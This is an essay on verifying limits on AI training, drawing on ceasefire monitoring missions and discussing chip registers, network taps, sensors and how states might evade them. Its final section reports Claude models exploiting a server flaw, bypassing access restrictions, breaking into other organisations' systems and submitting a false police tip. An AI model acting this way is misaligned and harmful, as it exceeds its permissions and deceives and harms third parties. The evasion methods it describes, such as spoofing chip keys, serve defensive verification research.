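Friedrich and Mackiewicz conclude that no party to a conflict should contribute staff to the mission that monitors it. That seems right, but Russia's membership in the organisation also helped monitors work on both sides of the front for nearly eight years, which a mission from NATO countries could hardly have done. An AI agreement could keep rival states in the monitoring organisation but remove the yearly veto, so that the inspectors' mandate would continue unless the parties jointly voted to end it. A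 government could still lock inspectors out of its data centres, but it would have to break the agreement openly rather than let the mandate lapse.

### What the parties have to do themselves

A joint commission consists of the parties, and nobody expects its members to be neutral. The Korean armistice created one, the Military Armistice Commission, alongside the neutral body. It had ten senior officers, five from each side, and no chairman. The officers were to meet daily and settle violations by negotiation.

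Members of a joint commission can do things that outside observers can't. A general knows which unit was near the incident and can order it back. He can also admit in private to a mistake that his government would deny in public. But if he denies the facts, the other side's general can't establish them. Observers can supply facts but can't give orders, so negotiators often set up both kinds of body. In Korea the neutral teams reported to the joint commission, which could not take final action on a report until it had the neutral commission's evaluation. The design was sensible, but it failed because both bodies were evenly split.

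Joint commissions are also easy to walk out of. Russian officers had left the joint centre they shared with the Ukrainians by 2017. In 1991 North Korea cancelled all further meetings of the armistice commission after a South Korean general became the UN Command's senior member. Colonels still met informally, though, and generals have held occasional talks since 1998, so it helps to have more than one channel. Verjee and Sticher want any new mission in Ukraine to include a joint commission, so that the two militaries can deal with minor infractions directly.

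An AI agreement could divide the work in the same way. Suppose the inspectors' count for a training run is 30 percent higher than the state's declared figure. Under the drafted clause, the state has 14 days to explain. Its engineers might show the joint commission that the inspectors had counted one job twice, or admit that a laboratory had started a second run without declaring it. The commission could then agree on a correction. If it deadlocked, the inspectors' count would stand, so neither government could overturn a finding by refusing to vote. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could become such a commission, but it has no limit to apply and no inspectors to give it facts.

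The armistice also shows how to keep one side from blocking an investigation. Inside the demilitarised zone, the senior officer of either side could send out up to half of the available joint teams at a time on his own authority. Elsewhere he could only ask the neutral commission to act, and its Polish and Czechoslovak members used that step to delay investigations. An AI agreement could give each party a fixed number of inspections a year that need no one's approval. The quota would prevent either party from using inspections to harass the other.

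### Who could be neutral about AI

By the Korean definition, a country would count as neutral if it didn't compete to build the most advanced models. That would admit the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC. But China would accept neither, because the Netherlands belongs to NATO and Taiwan, which China claims as its own, relies on American arms for its defence. Switzerland, India, Brazil and Singapore are more plausible, yet they too need chips from American companies and their suppliers. A government that needs American export licences for its data centres might hesitate to send inspectors who would embarrass the United States. China could use its trade ties to apply similar pressure.

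A country may also stop being neutral. Sweden, one of the UNC's two choices in 1953, joined NATO in 2024. North Korea lost faith in its own nominees once communism collapsed in Europe, so it removed the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993 and forced the Poles out in 1995. If a neutral country joined new controls on chip exports to China, its inspectors could end up in the same position as the Swedes in Sri Lanka. An AI agreement should therefore name replacement countries in advance. Requiring both parties to consent to any change is not enough, because the Sri Lankan ceasefire had that rule and the monitors' governments withdrew them anyway.

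A mixed inspectorate may be more realistic than a purely neutral one. American and Chinese specialists could work in pairs, alongside technical staff from other countries and under a head both governments accept. In Sri Lanka, Norway consulted both parties before appointing Henricsson (Norwegian Government (2006)). Under the Korean armistice, a report by a single team member counted only as "information". To avoid the deadlock seen in Korea, each specialist should be able to file a finding that the joint commission has to consider.

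Qualified inspectors will be harder to find than people from neutral countries. The OSCE relied on whoever governments offered, and in the early years some highly qualified people drove armoured vehicles while the mission lacked specialists in drone imagery. The people who best know how to hide a training run have mostly worked for AI companies, and many own shares in them or hope to return. An inspectorate would do better to hire directly, pay well, and require recruits to sell their shares and wait some years before going back. This requires secure funding. Equal contributions, as in Korea, would be a fair start, but the parties should pay several years in advance so that neither can punish the inspectorate for a report by withholding its share.

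### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Even a neutral inspector can endanger the country that admits him. Arms races are expensive, and rivals could save money by agreeing to build less, yet they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the monitoring that agreements need, which reveals more than whether a country is complying. Inspectors who can confirm that a country has no forbidden missiles may also learn where its permitted ones are and how to destroy them.

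Let T₁ be the least transparency that would assure a rival of compliance, and T₂ the most that the inspected state can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

T₁ ≤ T₂.

If T₁ is higher, every possible arrangement is either too weak to trust or too revealing to accept, even when both states would prefer to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. It is hard to tell from such cases how much fear of exposure blocked an agreement and how much governments used it as an excuse.

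The problem is in some ways worse for AI. Knowing a missile's location helps a rival only if the rival attacks, but a better training method is useful immediately, and an inspector can take it home just by remembering it. A leak could even defeat the purpose of the agreement by making the rival's models more capable.

Negotiators can raise T₂, the amount a state can safely reveal, by using neutral inspectors, who do not pass what they learn straight to the rival. That benefit disappears if the inspectors leak, as the Americans believed the Poles and Czechoslovaks did in Korea. Negotiators can also lower T₁, the amount inspectors need to see, by choosing methods that establish the same fact from less information. The Korean armistice tried this by letting inspectors count aircraft without giving them the right to examine secret designs. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly declare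 their hardware in confidence to a central verifier, as states do with nuclear material, instead of publishing it.

An inventory doesn't show what the chips did, so inspectors would also have to check the computing itself. A developer could save its work at regular intervals during a training run and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each saved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors would later pick some intervals at random. A sealed computer inside the data centre would repeat the calculations for those intervals and report only whether the results matched, so the inspectors would never see the model or the data. If 5 percent of the intervals were false, checking 60 would give about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching at least one. However, both governments would have to trust the sealed computer, and the method would not detect a run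 that the developer never declared.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

Three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI, at the company's invitation, investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The Chinese government could hardly rely on investigators invited by an American company when deciding whether to hold back its own laboratories. Inspectors would need a right of entry that the company could not withdraw, and enough time to read the records themselves.

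Companies would still want to black out trade secrets before anyone published a report. Under a treaty, inspectors from both sides could read the full evidence on the company's premises and certify that the redactions hid nothing that would change the conclusion. Publication delays would also need a maximum length. A company can reasonably ask for a month to protect a trade secret, but a large cluster could exceed a training limit within days, so the inspectors should be able to tell the joint commission about a suspected breach immediately, even if the public has to wait for the report.

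## Remote sensing and on-site inspection

A right of entry is of limited use to inspectors who can't be everywhere at once. The OSCE's monitors in Ukraine had to watch a front line nearly 500 kilometres long, much of it mined, so they relied on drones, cameras and satellite images more than any earlier ceasefire mission had. People on both sides of the line shot at this equipment, and it was also jammed.

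### What drones and cameras added in Ukraine

With this equipment, about 600 monitors could cover 15,000 square kilometres, according to Charap and colleagues. It was most useful at night, when patrols could do little and half of the violations the mission observed took place. After a landmine killed a medic in April 2017, the mission confined its vehicles to paved roads, so it needed drones to see what was in the fields. The same rule made some medium-range drones harder to use, because they have to land on soft ground.

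OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) reports that the Special Monitoring Mission (SMM) made 1,603 drone flights in the second half of 2020. Patrols launched most of them, using small drones with a range of up to 5 kilometres. Just 141 were long-range flights, but these were the only way the mission could watch for long periods in areas patrols couldn't reach, such as parts of the Russian border. Satellite images showed areas further behind the front, where withdrawn weapons were supposed to be.

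The mission also had 27 fixed cameras that recorded day and night. Nineteen were in government territory, four in separatist territory and four in between. The separatists would not give the support needed to install more on their side, so most of the cameras were where the mission already had the best access.

The UN force in Cyprus used cameras more modestly. In 2005 it shrank by 30 percent, from 1,224 personnel to 860. It put six cameras along the buffer zone in the centre of Nicosia, where violations were most frequent, and set up an operations centre that could send a patrol to whatever the cameras picked up. This works in a city, where a patrol can arrive within minutes, but it would have been much harder in the Donbas.

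Some newer sensors don't have to be near the front. European Leadership Network (2025) recommends detecting explosions from the small vibrations they cause in the ground and air. The Norwegian research institute NORSAR has used this method to locate artillery and missile strikes in Ukraine from very far away. Distant sensors are harder to shoot at, but these detect only explosions, so they would miss a howitzer parked in a forbidden zone.

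### Jamming, gunfire and closed checkpoints

Drones navigate by satellite signals, which jammers on the ground can drown out. In the second half of 2020, the mission recorded interference it attributed to jamming or probable jamming on 98 of its 141 long-range drone flights (70 percent). Its smaller drones had 201 such cases in 1,462 flights. People also fired at the drones 17 times, nine in government territory and eight in separatist territory, although both sides had given security guarantees and knew about the flights in advance.

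Restrictions on monitors' movement were much less evenly spread. Monitors faced 193 restrictions in eastern Ukraine, including 134 outright denials, and 93 percent of the restrictions were in separatist territory. In the border areas outside government control in Luhansk region, they faced restrictions on 32 of 55 visits.

The fall to 193 restrictions, from 659 in the previous six months, is weak evidence of better access, because the mission had cut its patrols during the pandemic and was sending fewer of them to the places that usually turned them away. In the separatist-held south of Donetsk region, 61 percent of patrols still met restrictions. Inspectors record fewer refusals when they stop trying to visit sites that refuse them, so refusal figures, including any for data centres, mean little unless inspectors keep attempting the same visits.

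A party could also disable a sensor and prevent its repair. Gunfire damaged a camera near Petrivske in June 2020, and it was still not working at the end of the year because nobody would guarantee the safety of the people sent to replace it.

Jamming was the hardest kind of interference to attribute. On the night of 29 June 2021, a long-range drone was trying to land at its base in Stepanivka, in government territory 54 kilometres north of Donetsk. Jamming disrupted both of its GPS receivers, and on its second attempt to land it went out of control, crashed in a field and burned. The next morning the mission sent two small drones to inspect the wreck, but probable jamming kept them from reaching it. The mission could not say who was responsible, because the jammer could have been anywhere within tens of kilometres and the mission had seen jamming equipment on both sides of the line (OSCE,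 2021).

### When better evidence changes behaviour

Researchers disagree about how much remote sensing helps. *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?* (Sticher and Verjee, 2023) calls its contribution "uncertain" in the subtitle. According to Charap and colleagues' summary, Sticher and Verjee argue that foreign governments are often reluctant to punish a violator because doing so may hurt them too. Clear evidence from an independent mission makes it harder for them to ignore the violation. It can also show that a violation was an accident or the work of a rogue unit.

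Both effects depend on what people do with the images. Kemp (2026) warns in *Enabling Peace* that without follow-up, technology provides only "real-time reporting of bad behaviour, with no consequences". Verjee and Sticher likewise want future monitors to help ensure that violations have consequences, rather than just count them.

Verjee later found that sensors can also encourage violations. The evidence comes from 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors about the mission in Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. Sensors create a new kind of violation, jamming drones, which is less risky than shelling the enemy. They also give the parties a reason to test what the monitors can detect. They can make older methods less credible, so that a party dismisses what a patrol saw because there is no recording. They may also improve the parties' military skills. Interviews can establish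 that these things happened, but not how often, or whether the mission would have done better with fewer drones.

At least two of these problems could easily arise under an AI agreement. Unplugging a sensor would be an easy way to break the rules, and a government could dismiss an engineer's testimony because the machine's records showed no sign of a violation.

### How many people the machines replace

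The front line in Ukraine is now far longer than the one the OSCE watched. Charap and colleagues at the RAND Corporation put it at about 3,300 kilometres in 2025, including Ukraine's borders with Russia and Belarus. They then calculated how many peacekeepers would be needed to cover that distance at the staffing levels of past missions. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for the OSCE's 600 monitors.

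| Staffing level | People per kilometre | People needed for 3,300 km |
|---|---|---|
| UN force in Cyprus, 1964 | 67 | 220,000 |
| Estimate for the Donbas in 2016, from a UN mission in Croatia | about 100 | 330,000 |
| UN force in Lebanon after the 2006 war | 125 | 412,500 |
| OSCE mission in the Donbas | about 1.2 | about 4,000 |

RAND's main estimate is that a ceasefire mission would need 330,000 personnel. Even the lowest of its three estimates is double the number of UN peacekeepers now deployed worldwide, so RAND concludes that any mission would need remote sensors.

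That conclusion is sound, but the figure is very rough, and RAND says it could be a drastic overestimate. Almost two-thirds of the 3,300 kilometres is international border. Kemp plans mainly for a front of just over 1,000 kilometres and thinks some other sectors may not need outside monitors. The force in Lebanon also had duties beyond monitoring. The OSCE had perhaps one-eightieth as many people per kilometre as RAND's headline figure assumes. They could count explosions but could not get into much of the territory. A mission's size depends at least as much on its tasks as on the length of the line.

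### Treating interference as a violation

RAND recommends that any new ceasefire in Ukraine treat interference with remote sensors as a violation and attach consequences to it. The September 2015 addendum to the Minsk agreements already listed interference with monitors' equipment as a violation that both sides had to respond to rapidly. Five years later, most of the monitors' long-range flights still met interference. The rule carried no penalty, and monitors usually couldn't tell who had broken it.

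An AI agreement could avoid the second problem. A sensor in a data centre is on one government's territory and behind that government's guards. The parties could therefore hold that government responsible for any gap in the data, whatever the cause, unless the government let inspectors in to repair the sensor within a few hours. The deadline would have to be short. In the earlier example, ten thousand chips each performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A one-day gap at such a site would hide about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, a third of the 10^24 limit.

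### Six layers of verification for AI

Ceasefire missions have used machines mainly to gather information. Grand-Clément's *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute in 2022, reviewed 18 technologies and concluded that they suit general monitoring better than verification. Most proposals for verifying limits on AI nevertheless rely on machines, because a human observer cannot tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it.

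The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe could help to check declared computing and to find undeclared computing, whether inside known data centres or in hidden ones:

1. security features built into the chips
2. taps on the network cables between chips
3. sensors that measure such things as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

Each complete layer is meant to verify compliance on its own. Satellite images, suppliers' records and searches for hidden sites have only a supporting role, because they are easier to defeat.

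The framework covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand of the chips in the example would perform about 10^25 operations in two months, ten times the limit in the draft superintelligence agreement. A country could therefore break that limit with a project too small for the framework to cover. States that want a low limit would have to accept either more intrusive verification than Baker and colleagues describe or more undetected cheating.

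The table compares the main methods. The judgements in its last column draw on Baker and colleagues' July 2025 assessment and on *Summary* (2026), an overview of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has a strong interest in showing that a halt could be verified.

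| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Access it needs | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data | Large buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | Small sites, and what the chips calculate | None for satellites; utility records for power | Usable now |
| Chip registers and supply-chain records | How many chips exist and who holds them | Unrecorded chips, and how anyone uses the recorded ones | Sales records and serial numbers | Paper registers could start soon; chips that report their location are not yet secure |
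| Physical inspection | Number and type of chips, wiring, signs of tampering | Past use and undeclared sites | Entry to the data centre | Could start almost at once |
| Network and workload monitoring | Traffic between chips, power draw, activity logs | Unmonitored sites and well-disguised work | Guarded devices inside the data centre | Still in development |
| Checks on declared training | Whether the declared code and data produced the declared model | Runs that nobody declared | Stored records and a computer both sides trust | Still in development |
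| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever insiders know | Projects with few and loyal staff | A private, protected channel | Ready, but with unknown effectiveness |

### Looking for data centres and chips

Satellites are good at finding the largest data centres, which need substations, cooling equipment and a lot of land. They are much less useful for finding clusters near the legal limit. About 960 of the example's chips can perform 10^24 operations in 30 days. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the cluster needs about 1.3 megawatts, about as much as a hospital might use. Nobody could identify it from orbit, and its electricity bill would look like that of any other mid-sized business.

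MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings. A register would list each chip's serial number at the factory and record every later sale, move and disposal. It would work much like the nuclear material accounts that the IAEA checks, and it would have the same gap at the start, because it would miss chips that owners bought before it began and didn't declare.

Chips might also help prove where they are. A server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, because the signal can't travel any faster. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its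 replies. According to MIRI, a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and use it to fake a location.

Inspectors can check a register by visiting the sites that hold the chips. MIRI thinks such visits could begin almost immediately with existing technology. Inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and leave cameras behind. An agreement on data centres would still have to specify who lets inspectors in, what documents are required and how soon entry must be granted, because ceasefire monitors have been kept out over such details. In November 2020 OSCE monitors in Ukraine found the gate of a weapons storage site locked and nobody there to open it. Two months earlier, an armed man had turned them away from another site for lack of a signed document.

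Chips that a country has agreed not to use would be easier to watch than those in a working data centre, and would need far less intrusive monitoring, because any activity would be suspicious. Kemp suggests surrounding withdrawn weapons with sensors that detect any movement into or out of the site. A warehouse of disconnected chips could be monitored in the same way.

### Watching the chips work

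Chips that could log their own activity would give the clearest view of what they do. But both governments would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, which Baker and colleagues consider a severe problem. Many existing chips might also need replacing.

A network tap avoids some of that difficulty because inspectors can add it to existing equipment. It copies the data passing between chips and turns each stretch of traffic into a digital fingerprint. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that only these fingerprints leave the building. The developer would store the copied data, and the verifier would later pick periods at random to check. A sealed set of computers would then compare the stored data from those periods with the fingerprints and report only what the two sides had agreed to disclose. Unlike the fingerprints of saved files described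 earlier, these would also cover work the developer did not declare, as long as the data passed through a tap.

The proposal is a working draft, and experts are invited to find its mistakes. The system is meant to use off-the-shelf parts and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. It depends on cameras, sensors or guards protecting the taps at all times, because no seal is reliable enough against a determined government. So even this fairly automated system needs people on site.

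Simpler sensors could measure how much power the chips use. MIRI notes that large-scale training requires unusually heavy traffic between chips, so patterns of power and traffic can help distinguish it from ordinary use. The patterns are less reliable if the operator tries to disguise them, and new training methods may change them.

Inspectors could also use power readings to estimate the total computing a site had done and compare it with what the operator declared. At a large site, though, even a small percentage error matters. Ten thousand of the example's chips perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days, so a 10 percent error in the estimate would be about 10^24 operations. That is the entire legal limit, enough to hide a forbidden run. At a site with a hundred chips, the same percentage error would hide only a hundredth of the limit. Power readings alone may therefore be good enough for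 small sites, but the largest ones would need more direct evidence.

Sensitive equipment also produces false alarms. Under the draft on network taps, the system would screen millions of jobs a day. Even if only one honest job in a million set off an alarm, there would be several false alarms every day. A software fault or a cosmic ray striking a memory chip can produce the same mismatch as cheating. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a breach, they would soon destroy the agreement, but if they routinely blamed faults, a cheater could use the same excuse. Developers need to run trials to learn which false alarms are common before the systems are used to judge compliance.

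### Checking that the declared run was the real one

A developer might give inspectors the record of a legal training run that didn't produce the model in question. The main defence is to repeat parts of the run, as described earlier, and check whether the results match. But identical calculations on AI chips can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to allow some deviation, and a developer can try to hide cheating within that margin. A developer could also prepare code and data specifically to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the problems researchers still have to solve.

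Inspectors must also confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses, because a company could submit a weaker one. MIRI suggests running tests in a protected part of the chip that confirms which model is loaded, but it doubts that current chips would withstand an attack by a government. Even if inspectors could identify the model with certainty, they would still find it hard to measure what it can do. MIRI writes that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

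### People who know

Whistleblowers can report what no sensor covers, including an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues want confidential programmes with a narrow scope, so that staff can report a violation without publishing trade secrets. Inspectors could also interview employees and compare their accounts.

The value of both methods depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each insider independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 insiders would have an 87 percent chance of exposure that year (1 − 0.99^200). With 20 insiders, the chance would fall to 18 percent. Real insiders' decisions would not be independent, since a government would choose them for their loyalty and might threaten them all in the same way. If AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people will need to know about the violation.

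In the second half of 2020, civilians in separatist territory refused to give OSCE ceasefire monitors information on nine occasions. Five of these were at hospitals and other medical facilities, where staff said they needed permission from the authorities. A hotline for AI whistleblowers would achieve little in a country where calling it is dangerous. States would have to offer whistleblowers protection abroad, such as asylum for them and their families.

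Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned of a violation, and other countries then have to take its word. Intelligence is probably more useful for telling inspectors where to look than for proving a violation to third parties.

### How much several methods add up to

Grand-Clément recommends layering different sensors, because one can make up for another's limitations and the system keeps working if one of them fails. If three methods each detect half of all violations and their failures are independent, a violation escapes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so together they detect 87.5 percent.

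If one shared weakness defeats all three methods in a fifth of cases, they detect 87.5 percent of the other cases, or 70 percent of the total (0.8 × 0.875). Adding more methods with the same weakness cannot raise the total above 80 percent. A fourth method that detects half of violations would raise it to 75 percent if it shared the weakness and 85 percent if it did not.

The most obvious weakness shared by taps, power sensors and repeated training runs is that they all fail at an undeclared data centre, where nobody has installed or requested them. They also all fail if the host refuses access. Monitors in Ukraine had a similar problem, since drones of every size depended on satellite navigation, and camera repairs and patrols both depended on the goodwill of whoever controlled the area. A state choosing a fourth method should therefore look first at what access that method needs. Once there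 are taps in the declared data centres, a modest whistleblower programme may add more to verification than a second, better set of sensors in the same buildings.

Either total would be well above the 32 percent chance of timely discovery that was enough to deter cheating in Gan's model. But the rates in this example are invented. Trials in which a team tries to cheat could provide measured rates. The team would have to attack all the methods at once, because testing each method separately would not reveal a weakness they share.

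## Incident reporting and attribution

After a camera or a patrol detects a possible violation, someone still has to establish what happened, decide who was responsible and tell the parties. This can take much longer than detection. In South Sudan, monitors took an average of 10.2 days after an incident to submit their reports in 2014, and about 49 days in 2017.

### From complaint to finding in South Sudan

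Civil war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, and the two sides agreed to a truce the following month. The Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), an organisation of East African states, both mediated between them and set up the monitoring mission. Verjee (2019), in *Ceasefire Monitoring in South Sudan 2014–2019*, drew on more than ninety interviews to describe how the mission worked and how its investigations could stall at every step.

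An investigation could start with something the monitors noticed or a complaint from a warring party or a civilian. But the mission never set up a way for civilians to complain, and most South Sudanese knew little about the mission. The main rebel group withdrew its representatives after government forces detained some of them in Juba, the capital, where the mission had its headquarters.

The monitors then had to reach the site. They were unarmed and needed United Nations soldiers to escort them, but those soldiers often had other work. The government could also ground a UN flight by withholding clearance. In August 2014 fighters aligned with the rebels took a team hostage, and one of its members died on a forced march. A team that did arrive might have only a day there, which one observer thought too short to investigate a firefight conclusively.

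Many monitors had never interviewed a witness or weighed evidence. At one stage the mission had only five women, and some rape victims refused to talk to male interviewers. No one had settled the standard of proof either. One observer was unsure whether it was "beyond reasonable doubt, or preponderance of evidence". A monitor who thought it 70 percent likely that government troops had fired first would blame them only under the second standard.

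Monitors also disagreed about what counted as a violation. One commander told an observer that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, was outside the mandate, although the truce required both sides to protect civilians. In 2019 the monitors wrote that they had to separate war-related violence from cattle raids and traditional rivalries. The distinction was reasonable, but it gave any commander a ready excuse for an attack.

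The United States Institute of Peace's *To Aid South Sudan's Cease-fire, Increase Transparency* analyses the reports that ceasefire monitors published on incidents up to August 2018. The monitors held government forces responsible in nearly 58 percent of incidents and the opposition in nearly 47 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because the monitors sometimes blamed both.

### How long the reports took

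The institute measured the time from the end of each incident to the day the monitors submitted their report.

| Year of the incident | Average delay in days |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 10.2 |
| 2015 | 16 |
| 2016 | more than 100 |
| 2017 | about 49 |
| 2018, to August | about 33 |

By the institute's own averages, reporting took about three times as long in 2018 as in 2014, although the institute says it took almost five times as long. It took nearly five times as long in 2017. The 2014 average also depends heavily on one report. The other 21 averaged 5.9 days, which implies that this one took about 100. The 2016 figure is high partly because the peace agreement collapsed that July and interrupted the mission's work for months.

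The public usually waited longer than these averages suggest, because the institute counted only the time until the monitors submitted a report, even if it was not published for months. The institute also had no data on reports that were never published.

A former American diplomat told Verjee that governments need a quick account if they are to react, whereas a court needs a thorough one. Better evidence might have justified some of the delay in the South Sudan reports, but lawyers and several observers thought the reports would be inadequate for any court.

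### Who could hold a report back

Finished drafts went to the mission's chairman, who was always an Ethiopian general. One observer who helped prepare the reports estimated that the chairmen rejected 30 percent of the drafts, and that most of the rejected drafts blamed the government. This is one person's recollection, and one of the chairmen complained that there were too many reports. But if the observer was right, the government's share of the violations was higher than the published reports indicate.

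IGAD's mediators could also withhold reports. They published nothing until August 2014, eight months into the war, and then only summaries. Full reports began to appear in mid-2015, stopped when the war resumed in 2016, and started again in February 2017. During a later round of talks, publication stopped again because IGAD's foreign ministers now had to approve it. IGAD's members included Uganda, whose army had fought on the government's side.

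A monitor recalled being told not to report a violation because IGAD officials wanted to deal with it another way. This can be reasonable, since a mediator may want to keep a party in the talks. But a former mediation official admitted that the mediators never used the formal reports and relied on informal ones.

Norway had a similar conflict of interest in Sri Lanka, where it was both mediator and monitor. The monitors there ruled on thousands of complaints, and the totals for each side reached the press. But according to *Aly Verjee's Oslo Forum Peacewriter Prize Essay on Ceasefire Monitoring*, the monitors did not "name and shame" violators, because this might have undermined Norway as a mediator. Whoever negotiates an AI agreement should therefore have no say over what its inspectors report.

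### Counting without blaming in Ukraine

The OSCE mission in Ukraine reported much faster, publishing more than 2,400 daily reports in eight years. According to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, it recorded over 1.5 million ceasefire violations from 2016 to 2021, or nearly 700 a day. But its mandate was to establish facts, and it did not determine which side had committed a violation. A report might give the direction a shell had come from, but readers had to work out who had fired it.

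There are good arguments for monitors not attributing violations. Attribution is often uncertain, and a party that monitors have blamed may stop letting them in. Some experts also think monitors are better at building confidence between the parties than at policing them. Friedrich and Mackiewicz accept that attribution isn't always necessary but believe it would have helped in Ukraine, where violators faced no other consequences.

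The case for having ceasefire monitors assign responsibility is persuasive because, without rulings, every incident in Ukraine remained open to argument. Russia repeatedly raised individual violations, even in calls between heads of state, to support its claim that Ukraine was the one breaking the agreement. Findings from the monitors could have settled some of these disputes. However, if the monitors had regularly blamed Russia's side, Russia might have used its veto to close the mission sooner.

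### What one accusation set off in Kosovo

A public accusation can change a great deal, as an earlier OSCE mission shows. In October 1998 Yugoslavia agreed to let monitors into Kosovo, where its forces were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA). The Kosovo Verification Mission wrote at least 91 daily reports over the next five months and published none.

On 15 January 1999 government forces killed about 45 Kosovo Albanians in and around the village of Račak. The head of the mission, the American diplomat William Walker, went there the next day, saw bodies, and told journalists that government forces had massacred civilians. The Yugoslav government said the dead were KLA fighters killed in combat. It ordered Walker to leave the country, then suspended the order under foreign pressure. Western governments summoned both sides to peace talks in France in February. The talks failed, the monitors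 left on 20 March, and NATO began bombing Yugoslavia four days later.

Walker's accusation did not cause the war by itself. The killings would have provoked outrage in any case, and NATO had been threatening air strikes since the previous autumn. But Walker, the head of the mission, made the accusation before forensic experts had examined the bodies, and the Yugoslav government treated him as an opponent afterwards. A slower, written finding would have been harder to dismiss as one American's opinion, though it might have come too late to have any influence.

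Saying little about other killings also had a drawback. The mission learned of the 25 January mass shooting at Rakovina within days. The authorities blamed the deaths on a traffic accident, which was not credible. The mission reported the shooting but did not follow it up while it was in Kosovo, so it never refuted the official story.

### How reports prompt compliance and defiance

Verjee later concluded, from more than 100 interviews and the archives of several missions, that monitors' reports create opportunities both to comply with a ceasefire and to defy it.

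A report can encourage compliance by turning a general promise into a specific request. In January 1999 the KLA released eight captured Yugoslav soldiers. The Kosovo monitors then reported that they expected the army to send its reinforcements back to barracks. The ceasefire did not require this, but the commander now knew what would satisfy the monitors. That month they also asked for access to all KLA detention sites, which the agreement had not mentioned, and in mid-February they got into one.

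A party can also learn from a report what it can get away with. In October 2022, troops in South Sudan turned monitors away from a military camp at Wunaliet. The monitors' report on the incident disclosed that they had last visited the camp 20 months earlier and that nobody had answered their letter of complaint. Any other commander who read it could see that monitors rarely visited and that little happened to those who refused them entry. Parties can learn just as much from gaps in reporting. The first report on child soldiers came nine months into the war, although armed groups used them widely, so commanders might have concluded that the monitors either couldn't detect them or didn't much care.

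Verjee's examples show that reports created these openings, but not how often anyone exploited them. The examples still give AI inspectors good reason to be careful about what they disclose. A report that gave the date of the last inspection, a power sensor's margin of error or the level that triggers an alarm would help a developer hide a forbidden training run. Inspectors could publish what they found and how sure they are, and put the details of their methods in an annex that only the joint commission sees.

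### Public or confidential

Zach Vertin, a former American official who worked on the South Sudan talks, believed that the mediator gave up a valuable negotiating tool by withholding the monitors' reports. Without a credible authority to establish the facts, both sides kept violating the ceasefire and blaming each other. Parties do seem to dislike bad publicity. All of those in South Sudan denied the monitors' findings at some point, which suggests that they cared about them. It is much less clear whether this concern made them fight less, and the people Verjee interviewed disagreed about it.

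Confidentiality lets a violator save face. It also protects a party that turns out to be innocent, and that protection will matter a great deal if most alarms are false. But confidential reports are easy to suppress, as the South Sudan case showed, because the officials who decide whether to publish them may have reasons not to.

An AI agreement could require inspectors to give every finding to the parties immediately and publish it after a fixed period, such as 30 days. A government could use that time to fix the problem but could not veto publication. Inspectors could extend the period once to protect a whistleblower. The period should be short because secrets are hard to keep when one party gains from a leak. According to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, for example, Russia leaked details of supposedly secret talks on Ukraine to the press.

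### How slowly a developer may learn of an incident

AI developers keep much better records than armies do, but those records are of little use until someone reads them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that the company had not intended its Claude models to take on real websites. For example, the models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a special access code.

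In one test, Anthropic told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

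Anthropic found the false tip in its own logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026), 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police had not known about it until then (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

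Nearly 90 percent of the delay came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. A legal deadline for telling the police could have shortened only the last nine days. To shorten the rest, the company would have had to search its logs sooner or more thoroughly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company had been searching its logs that summer for more serious incidents. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company discovered a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The Philadelphia tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published the results.

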